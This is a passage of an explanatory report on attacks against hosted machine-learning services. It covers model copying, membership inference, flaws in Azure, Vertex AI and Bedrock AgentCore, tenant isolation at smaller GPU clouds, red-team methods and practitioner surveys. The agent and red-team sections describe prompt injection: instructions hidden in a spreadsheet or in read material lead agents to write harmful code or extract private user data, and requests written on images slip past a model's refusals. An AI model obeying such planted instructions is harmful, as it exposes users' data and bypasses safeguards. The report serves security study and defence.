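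The tests favoured the copier because the pictures used for training and for measuring fidelity usually came from the same collection. A copier with unsuitable pictures does much worse. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attempt to copy a classifier of tissue images by sending it mostly unrelated pictures. The target was right about 86% of the time, and the copies were right about 35% to 40% of the time. The number of queries also matters, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls it inseparable from any reported fidelity.

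### From copies to training data

Copying a model can help an attacker learn about its training data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a simple face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An existing attack could reconstruct a recognisable face by searching for the image that the model most confidently matched to a given person, but it needed about 20,600 queries per face. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, after which the researchers could reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer.

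This technique, called model inversion, produces a typical example of a class. It reveals a person's face only if every photograph in the class shows that person; a typical image of a truck would expose nobody. Membership inference tests whether a specific record that the attacker already has was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that the person has the disease.

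Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, based their test on the observation that classifiers often behave differently on records they have seen in training. The difference can be subtle and varies between models, so they trained another classifier to recognise it:

1. They trained several "shadow models" on data resembling the target's, using the same cloud service where possible.
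2. They queried each shadow model with records from its own training data and with records it had never seen.
3. They labelled the resulting scores "in" or "out", which they could do because they had chosen the training data themselves.
4. They trained an attack model to tell the two sets of scores apart, then gave it the target's scores for the record in question.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested an attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. The models were trained with the Google Prediction API and Amazon Machine Learning. One task was to sort shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases, using 10,000 training records. Half of the records tested were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attack identified a record as training data, it was right a median of 94% of the time across the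 100 groups for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's model with default settings. It also identified nearly all the training records among those tested.

Google shut down its Prediction API in 2018, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment.

### The role of overfitting

A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data. The results for Google's models show how closely overfitting was related to the leak. Precision here is the share of records identified as training data that really were training data.

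| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shoppers, 2 groups | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shoppers, 10 groups | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shoppers, 50 groups | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shoppers, 100 groups | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

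The attack was no better than guessing when the model was about as accurate on new data as on its training data. The number of classes probably matters too, since a model with more classes returns more scores and has to retain more detail about its training data. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage. One of the Amazon models was right on 100% of its training data and 50.4% of new data, a wider gap than Google's model had, but it leaked less.

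The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look more useful than it might be in practice. The reported figures for the 100-group model imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, about 13% of the flagged records would belong to members. An attacker checking a few people who were already likely to be in the training data would learn far more than one searching a whole population.

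The attack also needs suitable data to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker without such data could generate artificial records by starting with random ones and changing them until the target model classified them confidently. This took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million queries for 30,000 records. Precision stayed at about 90%, but the attack found only about half of the training records. Shokri and colleagues warned that the method might not work for high-resolution images.

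According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Yeom and colleagues found that a simpler test works almost as well as training an attack model. The test treats any record with a score above a fixed threshold as a member of the training data.

None of these experiments tested a provider's ready-made image classifier. Models like SafeSearch may leak less if their training sets are larger and more varied, but an outsider cannot check this without knowing which images the models were trained on.

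### What the defences cost customers

Returning less information partly protects training data. In tests on a local version of the shopping model, rounding scores to one decimal place reduced the membership attack's accuracy only from 92% to 89%. Returning only the label reduced it to 66%. The remaining leak came from the model's mistakes, which followed different patterns for records inside and outside the training data.

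However, hiding scores makes the service less useful to honest customers. A marketplace needs scores to decide which photographs are doubtful enough to send to human reviewers, and to set a stricter threshold for a children's section than for the rest of the site. Coarser scores preserve some of this flexibility, but Liang and colleagues found that they weaken copying without preventing it.

Reducing overfitting can weaken the attack without making the model less accurate. Shokri and colleagues used regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large parameters during training. A moderate amount reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. A larger amount brought the attack's accuracy close to that of guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy to 63%.

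Differential privacy goes further by limiting how much any single training record can influence the model. This gives a mathematical guarantee against this kind of membership inference, but often makes the model considerably less accurate. Differential privacy does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a model whose parameters are all set to zero, whatever the training data, which is perfectly private but which anyone can copy.

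Providers can also look for copying in their traffic, but the detectors that catch evasion attacks are poorly suited to this because they search for many versions of one picture, while a copier sends thousands of different pictures. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models, notes that each query can look plausible by itself, so a provider has to examine traffic over time. Even then, the 12,200 queries used to copy Microsoft's classifier are less than a tenth of what the property company CoStar sends to Amazon's service in a day. A strict limit on volume would therefore block large customers long before it stopped a copier who spread the queries over time. Zhao and colleagues consider protection and performance particularly difficult to balance in high-stakes applications, where degraded answers do customers the most harm.

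### Whether anyone has copied a commercial classifier

Researchers have copied commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but none of the studies described here documents a competitor or criminal doing so. Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a real-world example of the danger. This is weak evidence, because criminals can imitate a voice from recordings without copying a classifier.

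The lack of known cases is weak evidence that copying is rare, because the queries can look like ordinary use and people who copy models have good reason to keep quiet. Copying may still be rare, since public image networks are free and a copy of a hosted classifier is usually less accurate than the original.

There is a stronger motive to copy language models, because their answers can be used to train another model in a wide range of skills. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through many accounts as a current threat to language models, and cites 2024 work in which researchers recovered some of the weights of commercial models by querying them.

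## Vulnerability research on the software and cloud around the model

Attackers who fool or copy a model through its prediction API use the API as the provider intended, by sending inputs and reading answers. Vulnerability researchers look for ways to make the surrounding software do something its engineers never meant to allow. They mostly examine five controls:

- Authentication checks who is making a request, usually by means of a password or token.
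- Permissions limit what that person or program may do. Programs have their own identities, called service accounts, and each one needs permissions too.
- Tenant isolation separates customers from each other and from the provider.
- Restrictions on uploaded code and models matter because a model file can contain program code, so a platform that runs a customer's model may also run any program hidden inside it.
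- Logging rules keep passwords and keys out of the records that engineers use to trace faults.

How much each control matters depends on the product. Customers of a ready-made classifier such as Google's SafeSearch submit only data, such as photographs. Platforms for customers' own models also let them upload models and run code, and agent products let a language model write and run code. A flaw in how a platform confines uploaded models is no evidence of a flaw in SafeSearch, which doesn't accept models from customers. Two products from one provider may share sign-in software or networks, but even then a flaw in one is only a reason to check the other.

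### Two flaws in Microsoft services

On 29 January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-21415) in Azure AI Face, its ready-made face-recognition service. An attacker who already had some access could fool the authentication check and gain more. The Hacker News' *Azure AI Face Service Vulnerability* (2025) reports that an anonymous researcher found the flaw and that Microsoft knew of code demonstrating an attack.

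Microsoft's public description of the Azure AI Face flaw is one 19-word sentence. It attributes the flaw to "spoofing", which in face recognition could mean holding a photograph or a deepfake up to the camera. If so, the flaw would be in the model. MSSP Alert's *Microsoft Patches Critical Azure AI Face Security Bug* reported that it was unclear whether deepfakes played any role and that Microsoft had confirmed that no attacker had used the flaw.

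The official record instead points to a flaw in the service. GCVE's *Azure AI Face Service Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, places the flaw in a general category for authentication checks that accept a false identity. Microsoft's severity rating also assumes that an attacker could read data, change it and interrupt the service, which fooling a face matcher would not normally allow. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about whether the damage could spread beyond the Face service.

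The other flaw, CVE-2026-85889, was in Azure AI Foundry, a platform companies use to build and run generative AI applications and agents. One important function had no authentication check, so an attacker needed no account to gain privileges. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 17 September 2026, credited the researcher Rémy Marot, and had no evidence of exploitation. Microsoft's description is again 19 words long and does not identify the function.

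Neither fix required any action from customers, because the faulty software ran on Microsoft's own servers and Microsoft could correct it for everyone at once. But customers can't examine the fixes. A company that kept its employees' faces in Azure AI Face can't tell from Microsoft's description whether an intruder could have read them, or for how long.

Customers might not have heard of either flaw under Microsoft's earlier practice. In June 2024, the company began issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft wrote in *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a notice about a different Foundry flaw, that "the purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency".

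Similar notices appeared during 2026. Lutra Security's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records one from April, and its *Azure AI Language Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records one for Microsoft's text-analysis service. The table includes nearly all the information in Microsoft's short descriptions of the five flaws.

| Published | Service | What failed | Did the attacker need prior access? |
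|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Azure AI Face | Authentication accepted a false identity | Yes |
| April 2026 | Azure AI Foundry | Permission check | No |
| May 2026 | Foundry agents published to Microsoft 365 | Access control | No |
| September 2026 | Azure AI Language | Missing authentication | No |
| September 2026 | Azure AI Foundry | Missing authentication | No |

### Service accounts and uploaded models on Vertex AI

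Researchers who publish their own accounts usually give much more detail. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running customers' own models. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the platform in its own Google Cloud project, a workspace with separate data, models and permissions.

One flaw involved training jobs, in which customers run their own code on machines that Google manages. The code runs under a service account so that it can fetch training data, but by default that account could also create, read, change and delete all the storage in the customer's project, read every table in the project's data warehouse, and list the project's other service accounts.

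Anyone allowed to start a training job could use those powers. For example, if a company kept its payroll in the same project as its fraud-detection model, a contractor hired to tune the model could have read everyone's salary. The contractor would have needed only permission to start training jobs, which an administrator might reasonably have considered harmless.

The researchers also used information from the training machine to download software from Google's internal repositories, which their original account had no permission to do. They couldn't determine how much more they might have accessed there.

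The other flaw involved uploaded models. Unit 42 simulated an attack in which an attacker publishes a model containing hidden code, and a data scientist downloads it and deploys it on Vertex AI. The hidden code ran under a service account with read-only access, which was still enough to copy every other model deployed in the project.

Those included language models that customers had adapted with their own data. Google had disabled the export button for such models, but the researchers copied their adapters, which are files of extra weights learned from the customer's data. These were the actual files, rather than the approximate copies that people make through a prediction API. However, an adapter is of little use without the base model it modifies.

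Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them, but Unit 42 doesn't describe the changes. It advises customers to check models before deploying them, let very few people deploy them, and keep test projects separate from live ones. Separating projects would have limited the damage, because in both cases the excess permissions mainly exposed data and models within a single project. Unit 42 did not show that one customer could reach another customer's data.

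### Passwords and tokens in the logs

Azure Machine Learning is Microsoft's platform for training and running customers' own models. Its users often work on compute instances, which are machines that Microsoft sets up and manages. In *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*, Surana, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes finding secrets in plain text on these machines.

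Each compute instance uses a password-like key to connect to storage shared by everyone in the customer's workspace. Surana found this key in the start-up error log, in the log of commands run with administrator rights, and in the settings files of two management programs. A web server's log contained the login token of the machine's owner, which the software had recorded when the owner closed a terminal window.

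The storage key gave access to the workspace's datasets, models, scripts and logs. The token let its holder impersonate the owner, with all the owner's permissions, for about 90 minutes on average. An attacker first needed a way to read the logs or files, but this was not hard to get in a workspace designed for sharing. Developers also send logs to others when they need help. Surana found a public GitHub discussion in which someone requested the contents of the folder where the start-up log had exposed the key.

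Microsoft grouped the findings under CVE-2023-23382 and stopped the software from writing the secrets. Its early fixes were incomplete. Surana found the keys in the settings files while working out how Microsoft had fixed the two log files. After the final fix, he checked again and found neither the key nor the token.

The dates in notices from the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for passing vulnerability reports to software makers, show how long such repairs can take. According to *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023), Trend Micro reported one of the problems in August 2022, and its details became public six months later. Another notice gives a much shorter interval, from a report on 4 October 2022 to a fix on 31 October.

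GCVE's *Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) reproduces Microsoft's instructions for customers to check which version their compute instances were running and update old ones. Microsoft managed the machines, but an instance could stay vulnerable until its owner updated it.

Surana later found a related flaw, CVE-2023-28312, in one of the management programs, which answered requests from other machines on the customer's private network without authentication. An intruder who controlled one of those machines could read the compute instance's service logs, including some of the commands people had typed and any passwords in those commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw by making the program unreachable from the rest of the network. Surana notes that an attack would have left no trace in the cloud logs available to customers, so the absence of reported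 attacks would be weak evidence that none took place.

### A hosted model that could reach the provider's internal systems

The flaws that Unit 42 and Surana found mostly endangered the customer's own workspace, while Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes one that endangered the provider.

Praetorian is a security firm that companies hire to attack their systems. During one such exercise, its staff opened a free trial account on a platform for customers' own models and deployed a model that would fetch and run code on request.

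Customers pay such a platform partly to run their code, so this alone was not much of a breach. The serious failure was in tenant isolation, which keeps customers out of each other's data and the provider's own systems. The model ran in a container, which separates a program from others on the same machine, but the container could connect to the provider's internal services and databases. Anyone on the internet could have opened the same kind of account within minutes.

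Praetorian lists what an attacker might have done next, such as stealing data or moving deeper into the network, but does not report having done either. It doesn't name the provider or describe a fix, so outsiders can't check the account or learn whether the vulnerability is still open. Its main advice is to block all connections from customers' containers to internal systems except the few the platform needs.

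### Agent products

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code that an agent has written, for instance to calculate an average from a spreadsheet. Someone can hide instructions in the spreadsheet, and the agent may treat them as part of its task and write harmful code. The code therefore runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the damage.

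AWS advertised one sandbox setting as offering "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a company that sells access-management software, found that the sandbox could still query DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric internet addresses. Each query can carry a little data out and each reply can carry a little back, so the researchers were able to send commands into the sandbox and take out files that they had filled with invented customer records.

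How much an attacker could take depended on the permissions the customer had given the Code Interpreter. A default role in AWS's starter kit gave it read access to all the files in the customer's main storage service, full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and access to all the customer's stored secrets. As with the Vertex AI training jobs, these broad defaults would have made a small security gap much more damaging.

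BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS introduced a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It maintained that the service was working as expected, because the sandbox needed DNS to reach the storage service. BeyondTrust disclosed the problem publicly on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the technique 30 days later, seven and a half months after the original report.

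AWS's defence is reasonable under the revised documentation but not under the original promise, which customers may have relied on when deciding what data to expose. The later fix suggests that AWS could close the gap, though perhaps not as easily as BeyondTrust had hoped.

Two other AgentCore flaws were in its software development kit, which customers build into their own applications. The kit includes a helper that installs extra software in the sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a June advisory, describes how a specially written package name could get past the helper's checks and run as a command. AWS tightened the checks, but researchers bypassed the new ones too, which led to AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) in July.

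*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commands did not escape the small virtual machine enclosing the sandbox. They could still read the temporary credentials that the Code Interpreter used to reach other AWS services. This was possible only if the customer was running an old version of the kit, called the helper with text that an attacker could influence, and had given the Code Interpreter a role with permissions.

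AWS could not fix these flaws just by patching its own servers, because customers' applications contained copies of the kit. It told customers to upgrade to version 1.18.1 and to fix any modified copies themselves. Customers who did neither may still be vulnerable.

Google's agent platform had a problem with permissions between agents. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had created a rogue agent using a single edit permission, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Unit 42's malicious model had a similar reach, as it could copy the other models in its project, but controlling an agent may also let an attacker act through it.

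### Tenant isolation at smaller cloud companies

Tenant isolation is hard to test at a large provider because researchers must avoid touching real customers' data. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which rates "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out graphics processors for AI), had unusually good access to these smaller providers, which gave it computers to test. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive tests of 32 clusters, or groups of linked computers, at 25 providers.

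They looked for known vulnerabilities and wrong settings, not new flaws. The table gives examples of what they found at different providers, most of which they do not name.

| What was wrong | What the testers could see or do |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date software for managing shared machines | Run commands in another customer's environment |
| A monitoring dashboard with an all-access key | Read every customer's usage records |
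| Wrong security keys on the internal network | See 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers |
| An old version of NVIDIA's container software | Break out of a container and control the virtual machine around it |
| A network card left in its default mode | Find an open link to the processor that can enforce separation between customers |

The first case in the table came from several mistakes at one provider. Customers shared machines and the software that managed them, and that software was more than two years out of date. Network rules did not block connections between customers by default, and a management program on each machine was reachable from the internet. The provider set up a second account for the testers, who then used their first account to run commands in the second.

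One of the provider's customers sold access to language models. Nanos and colleagues argue that an intruder could have read the prompts of that company's users, or altered the model's replies to include a harmful command that a coding agent might run. They did not try this on the customer. The provider fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading, after several reminders over a few months.

The upgraded product was vCluster, which divides a cluster among customers. Its maker responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had configured the product against the maker's explicit recommendations. The maker has an interest in blaming the settings, but Nanos and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

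The dashboard separated customers' records only on the screen, and the key behind it could fetch records for all customers, including banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. The records included processor use, project names and request counts, which can reveal what a customer is working on but are much less sensitive than its files. The provider fixed the flaw within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix.

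A further barrier often limited the damage. At several providers, the testers escaped from a container but were still inside a virtual machine, which they did not try to escape. Where a container was the only barrier, the same flaw could have exposed other customers on the machine. Nanos and colleagues therefore recommend designs in which no single mistake lets one customer reach another.

These results apply mainly to companies that rent out computing power, not to the ready-made classifiers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The tests did include Azure, where Nanos and colleagues found a graphics driver older than their recommended minimum. An old driver may contain a known flaw, but the version number alone doesn't show that an attacker could have used such a flaw to reach another customer.

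### What vulnerability reports cannot show

A working demonstration shows that a control failed in the system tested, but not how common such failures are. The evidence is stronger when the provider confirms the flaw, as Google, Microsoft and AWS did by issuing fixes, and weaker when the provider is unnamed, as in Praetorian's account.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of services tested and the number that failed. Unit 42, Surana, BeyondTrust and Praetorian describe what they found, but not how many other services they examined without finding anything. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers and say in their title that "most" are bad at security, but they do not report how many failed each test. Even those counts would cover only companies that had supplied a cluster for testing.

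Counting CVEs does not solve the problem, because the count also depends on how hard people look and what providers choose to publish. Microsoft's 2024 policy would increase its count even if its services were no less secure than before. Nanos and colleagues found that CVEs rose at organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI, compared with organisations outside it. More searching probably explains much of the rise, though they point out that members also gain publicity from reporting many fixes. A count can also miss problems like the AgentCore sandbox's DNS access, which AWS for a time treated as intended behaviour.

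Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Unit 42 ends its account by recommending a Palo Alto Networks product, and BeyondTrust, which found overly broad permissions, sells software for managing them. SemiAnalysis says the loudest voices in AI security have something to sell, and it sells research itself and offers a free tool for the checks it recommends. These interests probably affect which flaws researchers look for and how alarming they make those flaws sound. They are less likely to lead researchers to report a flaw that doesn't exist, since a provider would have little reason to fix it.

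Providers have an interest in getting unfavorable findings removed or softened. Nanos and colleagues report that one company's marketing team asked them twice to remove or reword an earlier finding, partly because it could harm the brand. The researchers kept the finding but corrected the month they gave for the test.

There is the least evidence about ready-made classifiers. Azure AI Face is the only clear example among these cases, and its flaw is one of the least well described. Such services are not necessarily safer, because outside researchers have far fewer ways to find flaws in the software behind them. Unit 42, Surana and Praetorian could run code inside the platforms they studied and from there inspect accounts, files and network connections, while a customer of a face-recognition service can only send pictures and read the answers.

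## Red-team exercises and surveys of practitioners

Most of the researchers described so far attacked either a model or the software around it. A red team, which an organisation authorises to attack its own systems, can attack both in one exercise, giving evidence of what an intruder could do to a whole service. Surveys of practitioners give evidence of which attacks worry the people who build and run such systems.

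### Stages of an assessment

The red team and the system's owner first agree on a scope: which systems and accounts the team may attack, whether it may touch real customers' data, and when it must stop. If a marketplace that screens sellers' photographs with Google's SafeSearch hires a red team, the scope could include the marketplace's application and its use of SafeSearch, but not Google's servers, because the marketplace cannot authorize anyone to break into them.

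The team might then work through five stages:

1. Identify what the classifier protects. Here it keeps gory pictures away from buyers, so the harm to look for is a forbidden picture on sale.
2. Map the layers between an upload and a listing, such as the upload form, the access token, SafeSearch, the marketplace's blocking rule and any human review.
3. Test the model with dotted or colour-inverted pictures, and test the software for exposed tokens, faulty permission checks and uploads that skip screening.
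4. See whether the findings combine into something worse.
5. Report the effect on the marketplace and its buyers, with enough detail for engineers to repeat the attack.

The fourth stage is the main reason to test everything together. Suppose the testers find the access token inside the marketplace's phone app. By itself, the token lets a stranger send queries at the marketplace's expense. The testers also find that some patterns of dots lower the violence rating. A seller who sees only whether a listing appeared might need many suspicious uploads to find a pattern that works. With the token, the seller can send SafeSearch up to 1,800 trial pictures a minute, read the rating for each, and upload only the picture that passes.

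Microsoft's AI red team also starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, an approach Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They describe each case by the system, the person the team imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. That person may be an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident. The red team only finds problems and leaves the fixes to the product teams.

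Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide the risk of an attack into its impact on the business and its likelihood, and say that red teaming helps to assess the likelihood. An exercise can show that an attack works and roughly how much effort it takes, but not how many people would try it, so it assesses likelihood only in part.

### An exercise on Microsoft's Azure

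Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, also called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft made a first version with MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government-funded research centres, and presented it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (October 2020). The catalogue grew into MITRE ATLAS, which now covers attack techniques and case studies.

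MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, so the number of entries doesn't show how often criminals attack AI systems. An early list of 11 cases, preserved in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, includes both a Microsoft exercise on an Azure service and the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse.

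In the Azure exercise, Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the team combined ordinary intrusion, such as finding a valid account and taking data, with attacks on the model. Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, lists the later steps. The team used the target model and its data to prepare evasive inputs offline. It then reached the live model through an exposed API, checked that the inputs worked, and replayed them to achieve its goals.

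The intrusion made the evasion easier. An outsider with only a prediction API must send queries to learn how a model responds, whereas this team could do most of its work without alerting the live service. A test of account security alone might have ended with a report of the data loss, and a black-box test of the model would have started without the data. The flaw that let Unit 42 copy other models on Google's Vertex AI could have made a similar attack easier.

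Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what appears to be the same exercise. The model chose which physical hardware would run the containers and virtual machines requested through a web portal. The team started with login details for the service. If this is the same exercise, it provides no evidence about the robustness of image classifiers or how hard it would be for an outsider to get the login details.

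### Simple attacks on generative AI products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and the team's early work included evasion attacks on older kinds of model. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues published lessons from more than 80 operations that the team had carried out since 2021 on over 100 products. These were mostly generative AI models and applications built on them, such as assistants that summarise email, rather than classifiers.

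One red-team operation tested a model that accepts pictures and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote such requests on a picture. The testers did not need the model's gradients.

Another operation combined several weaknesses. The team used prompts in a language rare in training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It then hid instructions in material the system would read, and these made the system write a script that called those functions. Running the script let the team extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this last step, because the data was elsewhere in the system.

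Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, and advise red teams to try the simple ones first. They base this on the team's experience, not on a controlled comparison of both kinds of technique on the same products. Microsoft also chose which products to test and which cases to publish, so readers cannot estimate from them what share of products have such weaknesses.

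The attacks would not work on an ordinary image classifier, which does not follow written instructions, but the advice about simple techniques probably still applies. Alecci and colleagues got 44% of flagged pornographic images past Amazon's moderation service just by inverting the colours.

### Baidu's development process

Red teams usually test products that already exist. Software companies also try to prevent flaws earlier, through practices called the security development lifecycle (SDL). Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the SDL to Code Red, a computer worm that exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server in 2001. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, and the SDL came out of that work. Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP.

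In 2020, Goodman and colleagues at Baidu proposed a security development lifecycle for machine learning. At the design stage, developers, testers and operations staff would learn about attacks on models. Developers would then add defences, such as blurring inputs and training on altered images, and testers would measure the model's robustness. Once the service was running, a second classifier would screen for altered inputs.

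As an example of the robustness test, they altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs and sent them to Inception v3, a public image network. Its accuracy fell from 77% on the original photographs to 52% with random noise, 30% with rotation and 20% with blur. They describe the blur as an attack with an 80% success rate, but that figure includes the 23% of photographs that the network already got wrong. Of the photographs it originally got right, the network got at least 74% wrong after they were blurred.

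Goodman and colleagues consider these simple tests more practical than gradient-based ones because attackers can rarely obtain a model's parameters. The simple tests also work on cloud APIs. The researchers based this view on their work with classifiers, five years before Microsoft's red team gave similar advice about generative AI.

The plan lists no task for the release stage. It gives developers no guidance on whether a robustness test result, such as 20% accuracy on blurred photographs, is good enough for release. The experiments test individual defences, so they do not show that teams following the whole process would produce safer services.

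### Whether real attackers compute gradients

At a 2022 research seminar on machine-learning security, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group from universities, Meta and two security companies, examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that academic research concentrates on sophisticated attacks against isolated models, while real attackers use simple tricks against whole systems.

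Researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples, the carefully altered inputs that researchers use for evasion. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. Most differed from anything in its training data. In a sample of 100 that looked potentially adversarial, the researchers found tricks, some decades old, such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

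This sample could have missed the attacks it was meant to find. It came from pages the detector was uncertain about, but a well-optimised attack might make the detector confidently wrong, so nobody would send the page to an expert. The data also covers only one product in one month.

A second case study describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers use rules as well as machine learning to block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The filter doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which action led to a block or whether a model was involved.

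Hosted classification services differ from Facebook's filter in this respect, since anyone with an account gets an immediate answer.

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort because it leaves out people's time. The same objection applies to most laboratory comparisons of black-box attacks.

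A review of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, just three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could identify such attacks. Others have since repeated the point without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection software, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as stating that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion.

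Flaws in the model still matter even if the title is right. A stretched logo that fools a phishing detector exploits a weakness in what the model has learned, just as an optimised pattern of pixels does. The evidence is a reason for defenders to test simple alterations first, but not to stop testing the model.

### What organisations said in 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Ten of the organisations used hosted machine-learning services such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

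All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three said yes, 22 said no, and three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. One security analyst explained, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

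The interviewers also asked which attack would harm the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples. The published choices add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each was supposed to pick one. This ranking may not apply to customers of a ready-made classifier, who have little control over its training data and depend on the provider to protect it.

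The interviews covered mainly US and European organisations, left out startups, and included ten cybersecurity companies. Even if the sample had been random, a result of three out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 3% to 31%. The study is therefore better evidence that many organisations were unprepared in 2020 than for any particular percentage.

### How many queries outsiders may send

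*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 271 people who worked with AI, 70 of whom completed only part of the questionnaire. The survey asked about access to their models, including how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares the answers with the number of queries needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion.

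| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access. The attacks in most of the papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but few practitioners set their limit in that range. Practitioners who allow more queries are also vulnerable, though, and about 24% of respondents reported limits that would allow an attack needing 1,000 queries.

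Hosted classification services are among the systems in the table that allow the most queries, since a paying customer can keep sending them as long as the rate limits and budget allow. Criticism of attacks for assuming large query budgets is therefore weaker for these services than for AI systems in general. The label-only attack published by Liu and colleagues in 2026 needs only about 20 queries per image, so it would fit within the query limits of even many of the stricter systems.

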